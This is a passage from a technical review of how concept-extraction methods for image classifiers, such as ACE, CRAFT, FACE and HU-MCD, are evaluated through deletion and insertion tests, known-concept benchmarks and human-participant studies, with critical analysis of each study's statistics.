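| Test | ACE | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, ImageNet | 0.691 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| Deletion, ImageNet | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| Insertion, COCO | 0.502 | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| Deletion, COCO | 0.577 | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |

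Bhusal and colleagues conclude that ACE scores substantially lower than the methods based on matrix factorization. This holds for insertion, but on ImageNet deletion ACE scores slightly higher than ICE. The difference is probably noise, since ICE's score had a standard deviation of 0.063 between runs. ACE's deletion score on ImageNet and its insertion score on COCO are both close to 0.5, the value for a straight line. A ranking that put one decisive concept at a random rank for each image would also average 0.5.

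ACE's scores are hard to interpret because ACE has no matrix $U$ whose entries could be set to zero. Bhusal and colleagues note that ACE works on image segments and that their reconstruction measures do not apply to it, but they don't explain how they adapted the deletion test.

The comparison also favours methods that preserve the network's predictions, because the deletion score cannot exceed $p_0 \times r/(r+1)$. For the COCO class "train", the network classified only 40 per cent of CRAFT's rebuilt activations correctly, so CRAFT could score at most 0.38 for that class even with a perfect ranking of its concepts. FACE has an extra term that encourages it to preserve predictions, and it kept 100 per cent accuracy on the classes in this check. Its high score therefore reflects better reconstruction as well as better ranking.

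Technical choices can change the score greatly. For the class "golf", FACE scored 0.92 on deletion when it started from a structured first guess at the two matrices, but 0.39 when it started from random numbers. Bhusal and colleagues found that scores also rose steeply as the number of concepts increased from 5 to 25, but part of the rise in the deletion score comes from the formula, whose maximum is 0.83 with 5 concepts and 0.96 with 25.

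Bianchi and colleagues compared ABC with CRAFT, but not with ACE, on 5,000 images from ten classes. For each concept, they used a map of how strongly it appears at every position, set the pixels above the map's 95th percentile to zero, and measured the fall in the class score rather than in accuracy. Under cumulative deletion, the score fell along similar curves for the two methods.

They also removed each concept separately from an otherwise intact image. The higher a concept's estimated importance, the more the score fell, and removing ABC's top concept caused a larger fall than removing CRAFT's. This test is more informative about individual concepts than cumulative deletion, where the damage from earlier steps affects every later one. If the percentile applies to each map separately, removing any concept also hides about 5 per cent of the image, which removes most of the advantage of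 large concepts. But a map has a top 5 per cent even when the concept is absent, so deleting "fries" from a picture without fries would still hide some other part of the image.

### How blank regions affect the prediction

All the experiments that hide pixels rely on the assumption that accuracy falls because the concept is missing, but it may also fall because a photograph with holes is unlike anything in the training set. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied this effect by blacking out small squares in ImageNet photographs. When they did this to a picture of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black.

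There were other cases like the flatworm. As more of each image was hidden, the predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was hidden, the new predictions mostly had little to do with its contents. The conclusions were similar with other fill colours, and with super-pixels instead of squares.

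They then showed how this can invalidate a deletion test. LIME scores the regions of an image by hiding them in different combinations. Jain and colleagues removed the regions that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50 and counted how often the prediction changed. They repeated this with rankings from a ResNet-50 trained with another random seed and from a different kind of network, and with a random ranking. The predictions changed at roughly the same rate for all four rankings, so the test could not distinguish an explanation of the network from a random ranking.

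Removing ACE's top five concepts could easily hide more than a quarter of an image. Some of the 80 per cent misclassification may therefore come from the holes themselves, although Ghorbani and colleagues used a different network. The holes can't explain the whole result if removing concepts in random or reverse order lowers accuracy clearly less when the same area is hidden.

However, random removal can bias some deletion tests. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes cases in which removing pixels at random changes predictions more than removing them in an orderly way. The scattered holes form a pattern that may itself affect the network's prediction. Removing ACE's concepts in random order is less open to this objection because it hides the same segments in a different sequence.

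Blank regions are a smaller problem for insertion than for deletion. They can easily make deletion look successful by pushing a prediction towards any of 999 wrong classes, but they would rarely produce the right class by accident. The successes in the stitching experiment are therefore more convincing than an equally large effect of deletion. A failure on insertion is harder to interpret, because a network may use a concept in photographs and still not recognise it on a blank background. This could partly explain ACE's near-random result in the HU-MCD comparison.

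One important exception is that the outline of a region can reveal the class even when the region is empty. For example, inserting only the sky around an airliner leaves an airliner-shaped hole. Work on a deletion test called ROAD showed this effect of outlines, according to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026).

### Attempts at a fairer test

Several changes to these tests address the problem of unnatural images, but each has a drawback.

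Vielhaben and colleagues proposed plotting accuracy against the share of the image hidden, and Grobrügge and colleagues did so. This prevents a method from doing well simply by hiding large regions first. However, hiding the same share can lower accuracy by different amounts, depending on whether the hidden pixels form one large region or many small ones. The result also depends on how well the method outlines objects. HU-MCD's masks can cover an airliner exactly, and hiding the airliner will lower accuracy even if the method reveals little about how the network recognises one.

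HU-MCD's layer-wise masking inside the network avoids a fill colour, but the few pixels it reveals beyond the edge of a mask may expose part of what the test is supposed to hide. Researchers would also need to use the same masking for every method to compare them fairly. Otherwise, a method could do better because its test images contain fewer artefacts.

Vision transformers process an image as a set of separate patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave some out. The predictions then remained stable or changed to related classes, and the network's own LIME ranking clearly outperformed a random one. Patches can't be left out in the convolutional networks that ACE was designed for, because these need a complete grid.

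**Retraining.** RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), by Hooker and colleagues, retrains the network on images with the same kinds of holes, so that the holes are no longer unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues found that training a ResNet with half the patches missing greatly reduced the problem. But the retrained network is not the one the user wanted explained. If it learns to recognise police vans by their wheels because the lettering is often missing, its accuracy is weak evidence of how much the original network relied on lettering.

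An algorithm can fill the hidden region with plausible content. Grobrügge and colleagues warn that this may restore the information the test removed. For example, if a car's wheel is hidden, a good algorithm will draw a wheel. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* describes a method that regenerates the whole input without the concept and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of randomly chosen items.

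FACE deletes a concept from the network's activations by setting the concept's weights to zero. This leaves no holes in the image, but it can produce activations that no photograph would. The test also uses the same concept vectors that define the explanation. It can show that the network's output depends on a direction in latent space, but not that the direction corresponds to the wheels in the picture.

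### Class-wide rankings on single images

ACE has a further disadvantage in these comparisons because it produces one ranking for a whole class. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the measures they adapted were designed for explanations of single images. If lettering ranks first for police vans but isn't visible in one photograph, deleting it removes nothing, and the concept that matters in that image might rank fourth.

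TCAV scores can also leave the order of concepts partly undetermined, because they don't measure the size of a concept's effect and several concepts may score close to 1.

HU-MCD and MCD instead rank the concepts separately for each image, by their contributions to the class score. Suppose the contributions in one photograph are 5 for lettering, 3 for wheels and 1 for asphalt, with no remainder. Removing them from the activation in that order reduces the score from 9 to 4, then 1, then 0, and no other order could reduce it faster. This follows from the arithmetic and would be true even if the concepts were meaningless. Hiding pixels changes the activations less predictably, so HU-MCD's success on images was not guaranteed, but its ranking still has an advantage over ACE's.

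Grobrügge and colleagues report using class-wide TCAV scores for ACE but contributions for individual images for the other two methods. Their result is relevant to someone explaining a single prediction, but it doesn't show that ACE's class-wide ranking is wrong. A more even comparison would rank ACE's concepts by their directional derivatives in each image, or use the class-wide scores that HU-MCD also provides.

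### Success without understanding

A concept can pass these tests without meaning anything to a person. In a network whose last layer is linear, someone could use the weights for the class "police van" as a concept vector. Removing this direction from an activation would remove everything that contributes to the police-van score, except a constant. Keeping only this direction would usually be enough for the network to predict the class. The explanation would be circular, because the concept is defined by the same weights that compute the police-van score.

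Less extreme cases are more likely in practice. If a prediction depends on a cluster that mixes wheels with road signs, deleting that cluster would lower accuracy, just as deleting a clean cluster of wheels would. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their concepts on people, and that the term they added to the factorization might affect how easy the concepts are to understand.

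When researchers have tested methods both by deleting or inserting concepts and by asking people to match images to them, the two kinds of test have given considerably different results. ABC and CRAFT had similar deletion curves, but people matched images to the right concept about 95 per cent of the time with ABC and 69 per cent with CRAFT. In the HU-MCD study, MCD did much better than ACE on insertion, but participants matched image regions to ACE's concepts more accurately than to MCD's.

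## Tests against concepts known in advance

Deletion and insertion tests don't compare mined concepts with known correct ones. Some researchers therefore run a mining method on images whose relevant concepts they already know, without giving the method those concepts, and check which ones it recovers. Leemann and colleagues did this with images of coloured shapes when they compared ICA with their own methods.

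Researchers may plant the known concepts in artificial pictures that they fully control. They may also take the concepts from photographs in which people have outlined objects and materials, or from industrial images where the task determines which features matter, such as a hole in a metal part.

### Fifteen shapes, five of which matter

Yeh and colleagues generated pictures containing up to 15 different shapes, such as a cross. Each shape appeared with a probability of one half, independently of the others, in a random position and a colour chosen at random from seven. They trained a network to predict 15 yes-or-no labels for each picture, all of which depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was whether shape 3 was present, and another was whether exactly one of shapes 4 and 5 was present.

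They then extracted five concepts with each of five methods: k-means, PCA, their own method (which trains concept vectors for completeness) and two versions of ACE. One version used super-pixels, like the original ACE, and the other used the same square patches as the remaining methods.

Twenty graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning judged the results. For each concept, a student saw the ten closest image patches or segments and picked the shape they had in common from a list of all 15. Each student judged two methods, so eight students judged each method. A student's score was the number of distinct relevant shapes among the five answers.

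| | ACE with super-pixels | ACE with patches | K-means | PCA | Yeh and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant shapes found (out of 5) | 2.75 | 3.0 | 3.75 | 3.875 | 5.0 |
| Answers that matched the majority (out of 5) | 4.75 | 4.625 | 4.75 | 4.375 | 5.0 |
| Automated alignment score | – | 0.741 | 0.864 | 0.876 | 0.98 |

Five random picks from the list would include about 1.5 relevant shapes on average, so every method did better than chance. But ACE missed about two of the five shapes, even though the pictures were far simpler than photographs.

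The second row shows that mined concepts can look coherent and still be wrong. Students who saw the results of ACE with super-pixels agreed almost completely on which shape each concept showed, yet nearly half of the concepts were irrelevant shapes or repeats.

Yeh and colleagues describe three failures of the other methods. ACE returned the same shape twice, one PCA concept showed two shapes in all ten examples, and one k-means cluster showed a shape that had no effect on the labels. ACE's results on photographs had similar repetition, with three ocean surfaces.

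The automated score does not involve people. For a concept vector $c$ and a shape $v$, it measures how often the strongest response of any patch correctly indicates whether the shape is in the picture:

$$\mathrm{Match}(c, v) = P\left[\mathbf{1}\left[\max_t \; c \cdot x_t > e\right] = z_v\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation of patch $t$, $e$ is a threshold, and $z_v$ is 1 if the shape is present and 0 if not. The alignment score takes the best vector for each of the five relevant shapes and averages the results.

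Since each shape is in half the pictures, guessing scores 0.5. If a method detected $n$ of the five shapes perfectly and guessed for the rest, its score would be $(n + 0.5(5 - n))/5$. By this formula, the k-means score of 0.864 corresponds to 3.6 shapes, the PCA score of 0.876 to 3.8, and the ACE score of 0.741 to 2.4. The k-means and PCA figures are close to what the students found, so it is less likely that the students' answers reflected only how the examples were presented.

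### Where ACE lost the missing shapes

Plain k-means did better than ACE, which also uses k-means. The main difference is that plain k-means produced exactly five clusters, while ACE produced 15 and then kept five based on their TCAV scores. ACE may well have found more of the relevant shapes and discarded them at the second step.

Yeh and colleagues suggest that their method did better partly because it can capture non-linear relationships, which a TCAV score can miss. This can happen with five of the 15 labels, which involve an "exactly one of" rule. But each of the five shapes also appears in labels that its presence can make positive but never negative, so TCAV could in principle have detected all five shapes from those labels. For instance, one label is positive whenever shape 1, 4 or 5 is present. Each cluster has 15 TCAV scores, one per label, so the selection may also depend on how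 the scores are combined.

If the network had represented all 15 shapes equally clearly, five k-means clusters showing different shapes would have included 1.7 relevant ones on average, but the students found 3.75. Presumably the network had already suppressed most irrelevant information by the layer that was clustered, which makes mining easier.

The experiment favours the winning method in several ways. The correct answer is by definition the set of concepts that suffices to predict the labels, which is what the method optimises. It also learns from the labels, which k-means and PCA do not use. Every method was set to return five concepts, a number that nobody would know in practice. However, the result did not depend on careful tuning, as alignment stayed above 0.93 over a wide range of settings.

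The results vary little between students (all eight who judged ACE with patches found exactly three shapes), but these students looked at the same five concepts. The spread therefore does not measure how much the result would change with a newly trained network or new starting centres for k-means.

Shapes that have sharp outlines and appear independently of one another are also about the easiest case for mining, because no method had to separate two concepts that usually occur together.

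### Defects in industrial images

In automated quality control, a network sorts photographs of manufactured parts into good and defective ones. An engineer knows what should determine the answer, such as a pinhole in cast metal, and can check whether the mined concepts include it. If the concepts instead show the background or a part's serial number, the network has learned a shortcut.

Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, argue that ACE is badly suited to such images for two reasons. First, the camera is usually fixed, so size is informative. One hole may be a normal feature of the part and a larger one a defect, but ACE enlarges both to fill the network's input. Second, super-pixels follow edges, and many defects consist of edges. Cutting along the edge of a hole removes the surroundings that show it is a hole.

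The number of super-pixels should matter a great deal for small defects. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, ACE's finest segments average about 630 pixels and its coarsest about 3,300. A pinhole five pixels across covers about 20 pixels, or 3 per cent of a fine segment and 0.6 per cent of a coarse one. SLIC is likely to merge such a small patch into a neighbouring segment. With many more super-pixels, the hole might get its own segment, which ACE would then enlarge to fill the whole input. Whether the defect is lost or enlarged could therefore depend on a setting that the user has no obvious way to choose.

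SPACE keeps ACE's overall plan but changes almost every step:

1. It cuts each image of the class into a grid of equal squares and keeps the squares with the highest average importance on a saliency map.
2. It repeats each square side by side, like tiles, until the copies fill the network's input. Nothing is stretched or padded.
3. It reduces the activations with PCA and clusters them with OPTICS, an algorithm that finds dense groups of any shape, so a concept that varies in strength need not be split.
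4. It builds tiled images from random squares of other classes and uses them as the contrast for TCAV.

The fourth step addresses a weakness of ACE, which compares padded segments with ordinary photographs. SPACE tiles both sides of the comparison, so the classifier cannot separate them by the tiling alone. The importance measure in the first step also suits small defects. It divides a square's total importance by the number of pixels with any importance, not by the square's area, so a small, intense spot can outrank a large region of moderate importance.

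Tiling preserves the size of the defect, but it creates seams where the copies meet and repeats a single pinhole in a regular pattern. A five-by-five grid would give the network an image with 25 pinholes, and probably no casting in the training data has that many.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared SPACE with ACE on three quality-control datasets. They report that SPACE gave better results and that resizing and super-pixels both made existing methods unreliable. SPACE changes the regions, the resizing, the clustering and the contrast images all at once, so its advantage cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. SPACE also benefits from its saliency map, which it uses to discard most of the intact areas before clustering. ACE clusters everything, and because most of a defective part is intact, it will produce many clusters of plain metal.

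For this reason, counting how many of ACE's clusters show the defect would be a harsh test. Clusters of plain metal do little harm if their importance scores are low. A fairer test would check whether the defect ranks first and whether a user could recognise it from the examples.

### Scoring cluster centres against human labels

Tests on artificial shapes and single defects don't show whether clustering finds the many concepts in ordinary photographs. Goldberg and colleagues tested this with three collections in which people had outlined objects, parts or materials. COCO supplied 5,000 images and 29 concepts, such as "pizza" and "vehicle". The other two collections were parts of Broden. Pascal supplied 4,503 images with labels for objects and their parts, and OpenSurfaces supplied 3,578 with labels for materials such as wicker and granite.

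One of the two transformers they tested on images was CLIP. They centred and rescaled the activations, ran k-means with 1,000 clusters on the patches from a whole image collection, and used each cluster centre as a concept vector. For each human label, they then chose the centre that detected it best on one set of images and measured that centre's performance on another.

An image counted as containing the concept if the dot product of any patch with the vector exceeded a threshold. The score, F1, combines two shares: how many of the flagged images really contain the concept, and how many of the images containing it were flagged. It is 1 only if both are perfect. The results for CLIP, averaged over concepts with more weight for common ones, were:

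| Concept vector | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator trained on labelled patches | 0.791 | 0.557 | 0.824 |
| Average of labelled patches | 0.718 | 0.546 | 0.792 |
| K-means centre | 0.701 | 0.533 | 0.786 |
| Separator trained on a k-means cluster | 0.713 | 0.530 | 0.774 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.578 | 0.479 | 0.668 |

K-means centres came close to averages of labelled patches, although k-means did not use the labels. In the second model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, the centres scored 0.730 on COCO and 0.798 on Pascal, better than the 0.686 and 0.680 from asking the model directly whether the concept was present.

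These scores need a baseline, because a detector that marks every image positive can have a high F1. If a concept appears in a fraction $p$ of the images, that detector scores $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.67 for a concept in half of them and 0.18 for one in a tenth. The study also includes a deliberately weak detector that uses one random patch per image. Its threshold could be set low enough to mark every image positive, so its score should be at least roughly as high as the baseline. With k-means centres, it scored 0.350 on COCO, 0.340 on OpenSurfaces and 0.423 on Pascal. The centres are therefore well above the baseline, though by less on materials than on objects.

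Training a separator on each cluster, instead of using the cluster's centre, made almost no difference to detection, although separators trained on human labels clearly beat averages on COCO. A separator trained on a cluster learns from labels assigned by k-means, and the centre already contains most of the information about what belongs to the cluster. If the cluster only roughly matches a concept such as cars, training a separator on it cannot correct the mismatch. The choice between a centre and a separator can reverse a TCAV score, but it matters much less for detection.

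The low scores for sparse autoencoders do not show that clustering is better. Goldberg and colleagues had to use autoencoders that others had trained. The one for CLIP worked at a single layer, 92 per cent of the way through the network, whereas k-means could use the best of six depths for each concept.

The result also depends strongly on how patches are combined. On COCO, k-means centres in CLIP scored 0.701 with the strongest patch but 0.543 with the average over all patches. From the average alone, one would have concluded that clustering finds these concepts rather poorly.

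### Detecting a concept without locating it

A vector can detect that a photograph contains a car without responding to the car itself. If cars usually stand on roads, a cluster of asphalt regions will be a fairly good car detector. The F1 scores in the table cannot distinguish a vector that responds to cars from one that responds to their surroundings.

Goldberg and colleagues also tested how well concepts could be located within an image, by comparing the outlined regions with maps of the patches that contribute most to a concept. For separators trained on labelled COCO patches in the Llama model, this overlap had an F1 score of 0.35 to 0.49, depending on which of nine methods produced the map. The same kind of separator had detected whether concepts were present with an F1 of 0.827. In one photograph, the map for "person" covered jars and pans in the background. The sparse autoencoder's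 concepts scored 0.30 to 0.34 on COCO, even with an improved procedure that starts from the most strongly activated patches in each image.

Some of the error comes from the methods that produce the maps, so these figures do not directly measure how badly the vectors confuse people with pans. They do show that good detection is weak evidence for a clean concept, even when the concept was made using labelled examples.

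Artificial images make the confusion easier to rule out. Goldberg and colleagues used 1,000 pictures from CLEVR, each showing a single red, green or blue cube, sphere or cylinder. K-means centres detected the three colours and three shapes almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.993 in CLIP and 0.997 in Llama.

This is encouraging because k-means might have formed clusters only for combinations, such as red cubes. If all combinations are equally common, membership in such a cluster would identify only a third of the red objects, for an F1 of 0.5. The result may be much better because a patch from the middle of a red face can show colour without shape, which allows k-means to form a cluster for red. Or the centre of a red-cube cluster may still point in a direction that all red objects share. In that case, the cluster would be less useful to someone looking at its examples, who would see only red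 cubes.

### Choosing the best match afterwards

Goldberg and colleagues could pick from 1,000 clusters at each of six depths in CLIP, so each concept had up to 6,000 candidates. The best match is likely to improve as a method returns more clusters.

Part of this advantage is luck. If a concept is present in half of 100 images, a cluster that responds at random agrees with the labels 50 per cent of the time on average. The best of five such clusters will reach about 56 per cent, and the best of 1,000 about 66 per cent. Testing the chosen cluster on new images, as Goldberg and colleagues did, removes this effect, because a lucky cluster falls back to 50 per cent.

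Testing on new images does not remove the rest of the advantage. With 1,000 clusters, one may truly match "umbrella", but a user without labels has to find it among the other 999. The score measures whether a matching cluster exists and does not penalize clusters that mix several things, repeat each other or match nothing. COCO has only 29 concepts to match, so at least 971 of the 1,000 clusters at any one depth do not count toward the result.

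The labels determine the depth and the detection threshold as well as the cluster, and an ACE user could not set the depth or threshold this way. The test also uses the cluster's centre as a direction, so it can succeed even if few of the concept's patches belong to the cluster. A high F1 is therefore weak evidence about the page of examples that a user would see.

The experiment with shapes is stricter than the automated alignment score. Every method could return only five concepts, people judged the examples, and repeats earned no credit. The alignment score can use the same vector for several shapes and ignores vectors that match none.

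Researchers could report the F1 score for different numbers of clusters, or for an equal number of random directions. They could also match each cluster to at most one concept and report the share of clusters that match. A low share would need careful interpretation, because an unmatched cluster may represent something real that nobody labelled, and finding such things is the main reason for mining concepts without labels.

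### When the network ignores a known concept

A miner that does not find a concept may be correct, because the network may never have learned it, even if the network's accuracy is high. In the experiment with shapes, shape 1 affects six of the 15 labels, and often only when certain other shapes are present or absent. The published rules for the labels imply that a network that ignored shape 1 could still predict up to 94 per cent of the labels correctly. For a network that ignored shape 3, which affects eight labels, the maximum would be 84 per cent.

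The method of Yeh and colleagues recovered all five shapes, and its vectors indicated their presence with an average accuracy of 98 per cent. The network must therefore have encoded all five, so ACE's failure to find two of them was due to ACE itself or to the way it was set up.

The caption experiment by Kim and colleagues tested whether the network used a concept, whereas recovering a shape from the activations tests only whether they contain information about it. A network could clearly encode one of the ten irrelevant shapes. A mining method that reported this shape would describe the activations correctly, but it would be wrong if it also labeled the shape important.

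Human labels raise the same difficulty, because they record what is in a photograph and not what the network relies on. The separators trained on labelled patches provide a partial control, since clustering is unlikely to detect a concept that they cannot. On OpenSurfaces, k-means centres in CLIP scored 0.533 and the labelled separators scored 0.557, so most of the difficulty with materials lies in the network's activations, the labels or the detection rule. On COCO, the scores were 0.701 and 0.791, so the activations contained information about the objects that the best cluster centres did not capture.

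## Studies with human participants

Only people can show whether a mined concept means anything to people. Researchers have tested this in several studies, but the tasks differ so much that the scores are hard to compare. A study can ask up to four questions:

1. Do the examples of a concept belong together?
2. Can a person say what they show?
3. Do different people give the same name?
4. Can a person use the examples to recognise the concept in a new image?

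A concept can score well on one question and badly on another. Ten patches of the same blurry brown texture belong together, but few people could name them. People may also agree that two of a class's concepts both show wheels but be unable to tell which concept a new wheel belongs to.

### ACE's two questionnaires

Ghorbani and colleagues used an intruder test to check whether a concept's examples belong together. They showed 30 people six images at a time and asked them to pick the one that was conceptually different. After four practice questions, participants answered 15 that used ACE's concepts and 15 that used hand-labelled concepts from Broden. They found the intruder in 99 per cent of the ACE questions and 97 per cent of the hand-labelled ones. Random guessing would find it in 17 per cent.

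On average, participants answered 14.9 out of 15 questions correctly for ACE's concepts and 14.6 for the hand-labelled ones. Both scores are too close to the maximum for the test to show which set is better.

The difficulty of an intruder test depends on the intruder, and Ghorbani and colleagues do not say where theirs came from. If it came from another class, a participant might have had to spot a patch of zebra skin among five car wheels, which requires no understanding of either concept.

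In the second questionnaire, 30 participants saw four segments of an ACE concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful group. They chose the ACE concept 95.6 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would give 50 per cent. But four similar segments look more orderly than four unrelated ones, so a participant could choose them without knowing what they showed. The task, which Ghorbani and colleagues intended as a test of meaning, therefore mostly repeats the first question.

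Participants then described the chosen group in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most frequent word or a synonym, and 77 per cent used one of the two most frequent words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

Participants agreed less than these figures may suggest. If 56 per cent give one name, 21 per cent give another and everyone else gives a name of their own, two randomly chosen participants agree with a probability of about 0.56² + 0.21² = 0.36. The true figure could be higher, because some concepts probably produced much more agreement than others. Some of the disagreement is also harmless, since "person" and "face" can both describe the same segments correctly. But people who think the network has a "person" concept will expect it to respond to a hand, unlike those who think it has a "face" concept.

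The naming task also lacks a baseline, because nobody named the hand-labelled concepts or the random segments. Participants saw the photographs that the segments came from, so many might have written "car" even for four random pieces of police vans.

### Matching new images to concepts

Zhang and colleagues wanted a test that an explanation could clearly fail. They designed a matching task to compare the three versions of their method, ICE, which use NMF, k-means and PCA. A participant sees a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each shown with five example images. The participant then picks the concept that matches the highlighted region.

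The study had 157 participants, recruited online and divided into nine groups, one for each method on each of three combinations of network and images. Everyone answered 15 questions after five practice ones. The average shares of correct answers were:

| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
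| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF had the highest score in every row, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. With about 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that NMF concepts are at least as interpretable as those from clustering. They also report that clustering beats PCA. The results support this for both ResNet50 networks, but the five-point difference for Inception-V3 could be due to chance.

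The network mattered at least as much as the choice between NMF and k-means. On ImageNet, k-means scored 21 points lower with Inception-V3 than with ResNet50. Readers therefore need to know which network was used to interpret a mining method's score.

Guessing gives an average score of 20 per cent on this task, but Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored less than that, which raises the baseline. Someone who guesses all 15 answers has a 40 per cent chance of being excluded, and the guessers who remain score 27 per cent on average. PCA's 38 per cent on ResNet50 is only 11 points above that average.

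On ImageNet, participants' confidence did not reflect their accuracy. With ResNet50, those who saw PCA concepts and those who saw NMF concepts both reported an average confidence of 78 per cent, although the PCA group got about half as many answers right. With Inception-V3, the PCA group was more confident than the NMF group but less accurate. Satisfaction ratings for the explanations also hardly differed between methods. On the birds, however, the PCA group was less confident than the NMF group (61.1 per cent against 79.5), in line with its lower accuracy. Asking people whether they understand a concept is therefore an unreliable substitute for testing them.

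Grobrügge and colleagues used a similar task in 2025 to compare ACE, MCD and their own method, HU-MCD, on ResNet50. Each of their 41 participants answered five questions per method. The five candidates were drawn at random from the ten most influential concepts of a class, and each had ten example images. Participants also marked the candidates they found recognisable and described each in one or two words.

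| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched correctly | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts called recognisable | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Concepts called recognisable and given a unique name | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |

Participants called slightly more of MCD's concepts recognisable than ACE's, although the difference was not statistically significant. But they matched fewer regions correctly with MCD. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class often resemble each other, so a participant could recognise each one and still be unable to choose between them. The last row supports this, because MCD's count falls more than the other methods' when it excludes concepts that a participant gave the same name.

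Participants could choose up to three candidates, or none, but Grobrügge and colleagues do not explain how they counted answers with more than one choice when calculating the matching scores. There were 41 × 5 = 205 answers per method, and the three percentages correspond exactly to 144, 88 and 64 correct answers. These whole numbers suggest that there was no partial credit, although half points could also add up to them.

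Without partial credit, two scoring rules are likely. If an answer counted as correct whenever the right concept was among those chosen, someone who always picked three concepts at random would score 60 per cent, and ACE's 43 per cent would be a very poor result. If only a single correct choice counted, anyone who chose two concepts because they were unsure got no credit, and the scores underestimate what people understood. Grobrügge and colleagues treat 20 per cent as chance, which is correct for someone who guesses a single concept.

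The ranking of the three methods is more reliable than their scores, because the same people answered under the same scoring rule for each method. A generous rule would probably favor the more confusing methods, since uncertain participants choose more candidates. The scoring is therefore unlikely to explain HU-MCD's 27-point lead over ACE.

Bianchi and colleagues turned the task into a game in which participants chose from three groups of five images. They compared ABC with CRAFT, using 20 questions for each, and did not include ACE. Participants earned one point for choosing only the correct group, or half a point for choosing two groups that included it. Guessing therefore averages 33 per cent with either one choice or two. Of the 217 participants, mostly university students, Bianchi and colleagues excluded one who had scored worse than guessing. The remaining 216 averaged 94.91 per cent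 for ABC and 69.33 per cent for CRAFT, and experts in machine learning did no better than the others.

The large number of participants makes these averages look more precise than they are, because each method had only 20 questions. The standard deviation was 28 points for CRAFT and 9 for ABC. If these figures describe the spread between questions, people matched some of CRAFT's concepts about as well as ABC's and found others almost impossible to match. If each question is treated as one observation, the 26-point difference would still be nearly four times its standard error, so ABC's lead looks real for the classes in the game.

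### How 99 per cent and 43 per cent can both be true

People found ACE's intruders almost every time but matched fewer than half of the regions to ACE's concepts. The two tasks have similar levels of chance, so guessing cannot explain the gap. A simple correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess. If a score is $s$ and guessing gives $g$, the share of answers that people know is

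$$\frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

| Task | Concepts tested | Guessing | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder among six (ACE study) | ACE | 17% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Intruder among five (CRAFT study) | CRAFT, non-experts | 20% | 61% | 0.51 |
| One of three groups (ABC study) | CRAFT | 33% | 69% | 0.54 |
| One of five concepts (ICE study) | K-means, Inception-V3 | 20% | 45% | 0.31 |
| One of five concepts (HU-MCD study) | ACE | 20% | 43% | 0.29 |

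The correction makes the gap between the two ACE scores slightly larger.

The networks also differed (Inception-V3 in ACE's intruder test, ResNet50 in the HU-MCD study), but this is unlikely to be the main reason. In the ICE study, k-means concepts were easier to match on ResNet50, so the change of network should have helped ACE. In the same study, k-means scored 45 per cent on Inception-V3, the type of network on which ACE had reached 99 per cent.

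The tasks require different skills. To find an intruder, a participant only has to notice that five of the images resemble each other. To match a new region, the participant has to work out what the examples have in common and decide whether the region has it too. ACE selects the examples closest to the cluster's centre, which makes an intruder easy to spot. A new region from the same cluster may lie much further from the centre and look quite different from the examples.

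The incorrect options also come from different sources. In the matching tasks, they are other concepts from the same class as the correct one. A participant may have to choose between a police van's wheels, its headlights and the road under its tyres, and the highlighted region may well include some of each. ACE can also return near-duplicates. If the options include its three ocean surfaces, someone who recognises the sea but cannot tell the surfaces apart will be right only a third of the time.

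An experiment in *CRAFT* suggests that intruders are harder to spot when they come from the same class as the other images. Participants looked for the odd one out among five crops, four from one concept and one from a different concept of the same class. Machine learning experts found it 70.19 per cent of the time and other participants 61.08 per cent. These scores are 29 to 38 percentage points lower than those in ACE's intruder test, which used nearly the same task. The mining method also differed, and CRAFT's square crops may be harder to read than ACE's segments, so the intruders may not account for the whole drop. Running ACE's original questionnaire with intruders from the same class would show how much of the drop they explain.

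The option to choose no candidate may also have lowered the scores in the HU-MCD study. A participant who knows the answer to 40 per cent of the questions would score 52 per cent on average if forced to guess the rest from five candidates, but only 40 per cent if allowed to leave them blank. This could explain some of the difference between ACE's 43 per cent and the 66 per cent that k-means reached on ResNet50 in the ICE study. The ICE study also made the task easier by highlighting regions only in images where the concept was especially strong.

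The 99 per cent figure therefore applies to the first of the four questions, under easy conditions, and the 43 per cent figure applies to the last. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants to use ACE's concepts to understand new photographs.

### Who ran the tests

In each comparison of mining methods, the researchers' proposed method won. NMF came first in the ICE study, HU-MCD in its own, and ABC in the matching game. This doesn't imply manipulation, since later methods should improve on earlier ones and the developers had specific weaknesses to fix. But the developers also chose the classes, the number of concepts and how to display them, which may have favored their methods.

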